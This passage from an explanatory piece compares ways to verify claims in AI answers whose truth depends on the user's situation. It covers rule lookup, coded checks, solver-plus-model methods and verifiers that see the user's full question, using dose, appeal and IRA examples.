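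They also expect a person or model comparing claims with legal sources to wrongly accept some claims and wrongly reject others. A grader may accept a source because it is on topic and overlook the condition that defeats it, as with the 30-day rule. A strict grader may reject a legitimate inference, or a claim whose source is missing from the stored collection.

Finding an error doesn't always reveal its cause. The 305% could have come from Missouri's limit or West Virginia's, and Feng proves that it's impossible to tell which one the model used from the question, the answer and the documented rules. With the most complete records, 36 of Claude's 62 repeated wrong answers and 41 of GPT's 68 matched at least two documented sources. Yes-or-no answers are even harder to trace, because almost any wrong "yes" will match a rule somewhere.

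### Which check suits which case

Lookup and calculation work best when someone has written the rule down. Appeal periods, Medicaid limits and IRA limits are all set out in official texts, so a program can store or calculate the result. No comparable rule settles whether someone with card debt should save an inheritance or how a recovering anorexia patient should exercise. Many other texts fall between these two kinds. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier combinations of language models and solvers worked only on tasks that people could express entirely in formal terms.

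Logitext keeps some conditions as ordinary text for a language model to judge, then combines those judgements with a solver's logic. It reportedly improves accuracy and coverage on content moderation, legal tasks and general language instructions. The same approach could help with tax rules that mix arithmetic and judgement, though the model could still judge wrongly.

The checks also differ in whether someone can list the relevant facts in advance. An IRA form can ask for age, pay, filing status and a few other details. A dose form is harder to write but still possible, since it must ask about illness and other medicines as well as weight. Nobody designing a form for exercise advice would think of every operation or past injury that could make an exercise dangerous. Giving the user's own account to a capable verifier works better in such cases, because the verifier can use facts the form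 doesn't ask for, as long as the user mentioned them.

A more precise check won't settle a verdict that experts disagree about. Claim 1 is false under both the British and Irish dose limits, but the correction depends on which limit is used. For other medical advice, even the true-or-false label can be uncertain, as the annotators' weaker agreement on the patient labels showed. A checker scored against such labels can be marked wrong for a defensible verdict.

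For Daniel's answer, a builder could check claims 5 to 10 in general form, look up the Medicaid limit, and use coded rules for the dose, appeal and IRA. A verifier with his full question could then look for anything the fields missed. This takes less work than putting every claim through every check, but something has to sort the claims first. If the sorter treats "30 days to appeal" as a general fact about the law, it reintroduces the applicability error before any of the better checks can catch it.

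Feng cites a 2021 estimate by Zhang and Choi that roughly 16.5% of the information-seeking questions in one widely used set had answers that depended on when or where someone asked. The share is probably higher for advice, which also depends on the person. So when it's unclear whether a claim depends on the user's circumstances, the sorter should send it to a check that includes the user's facts.
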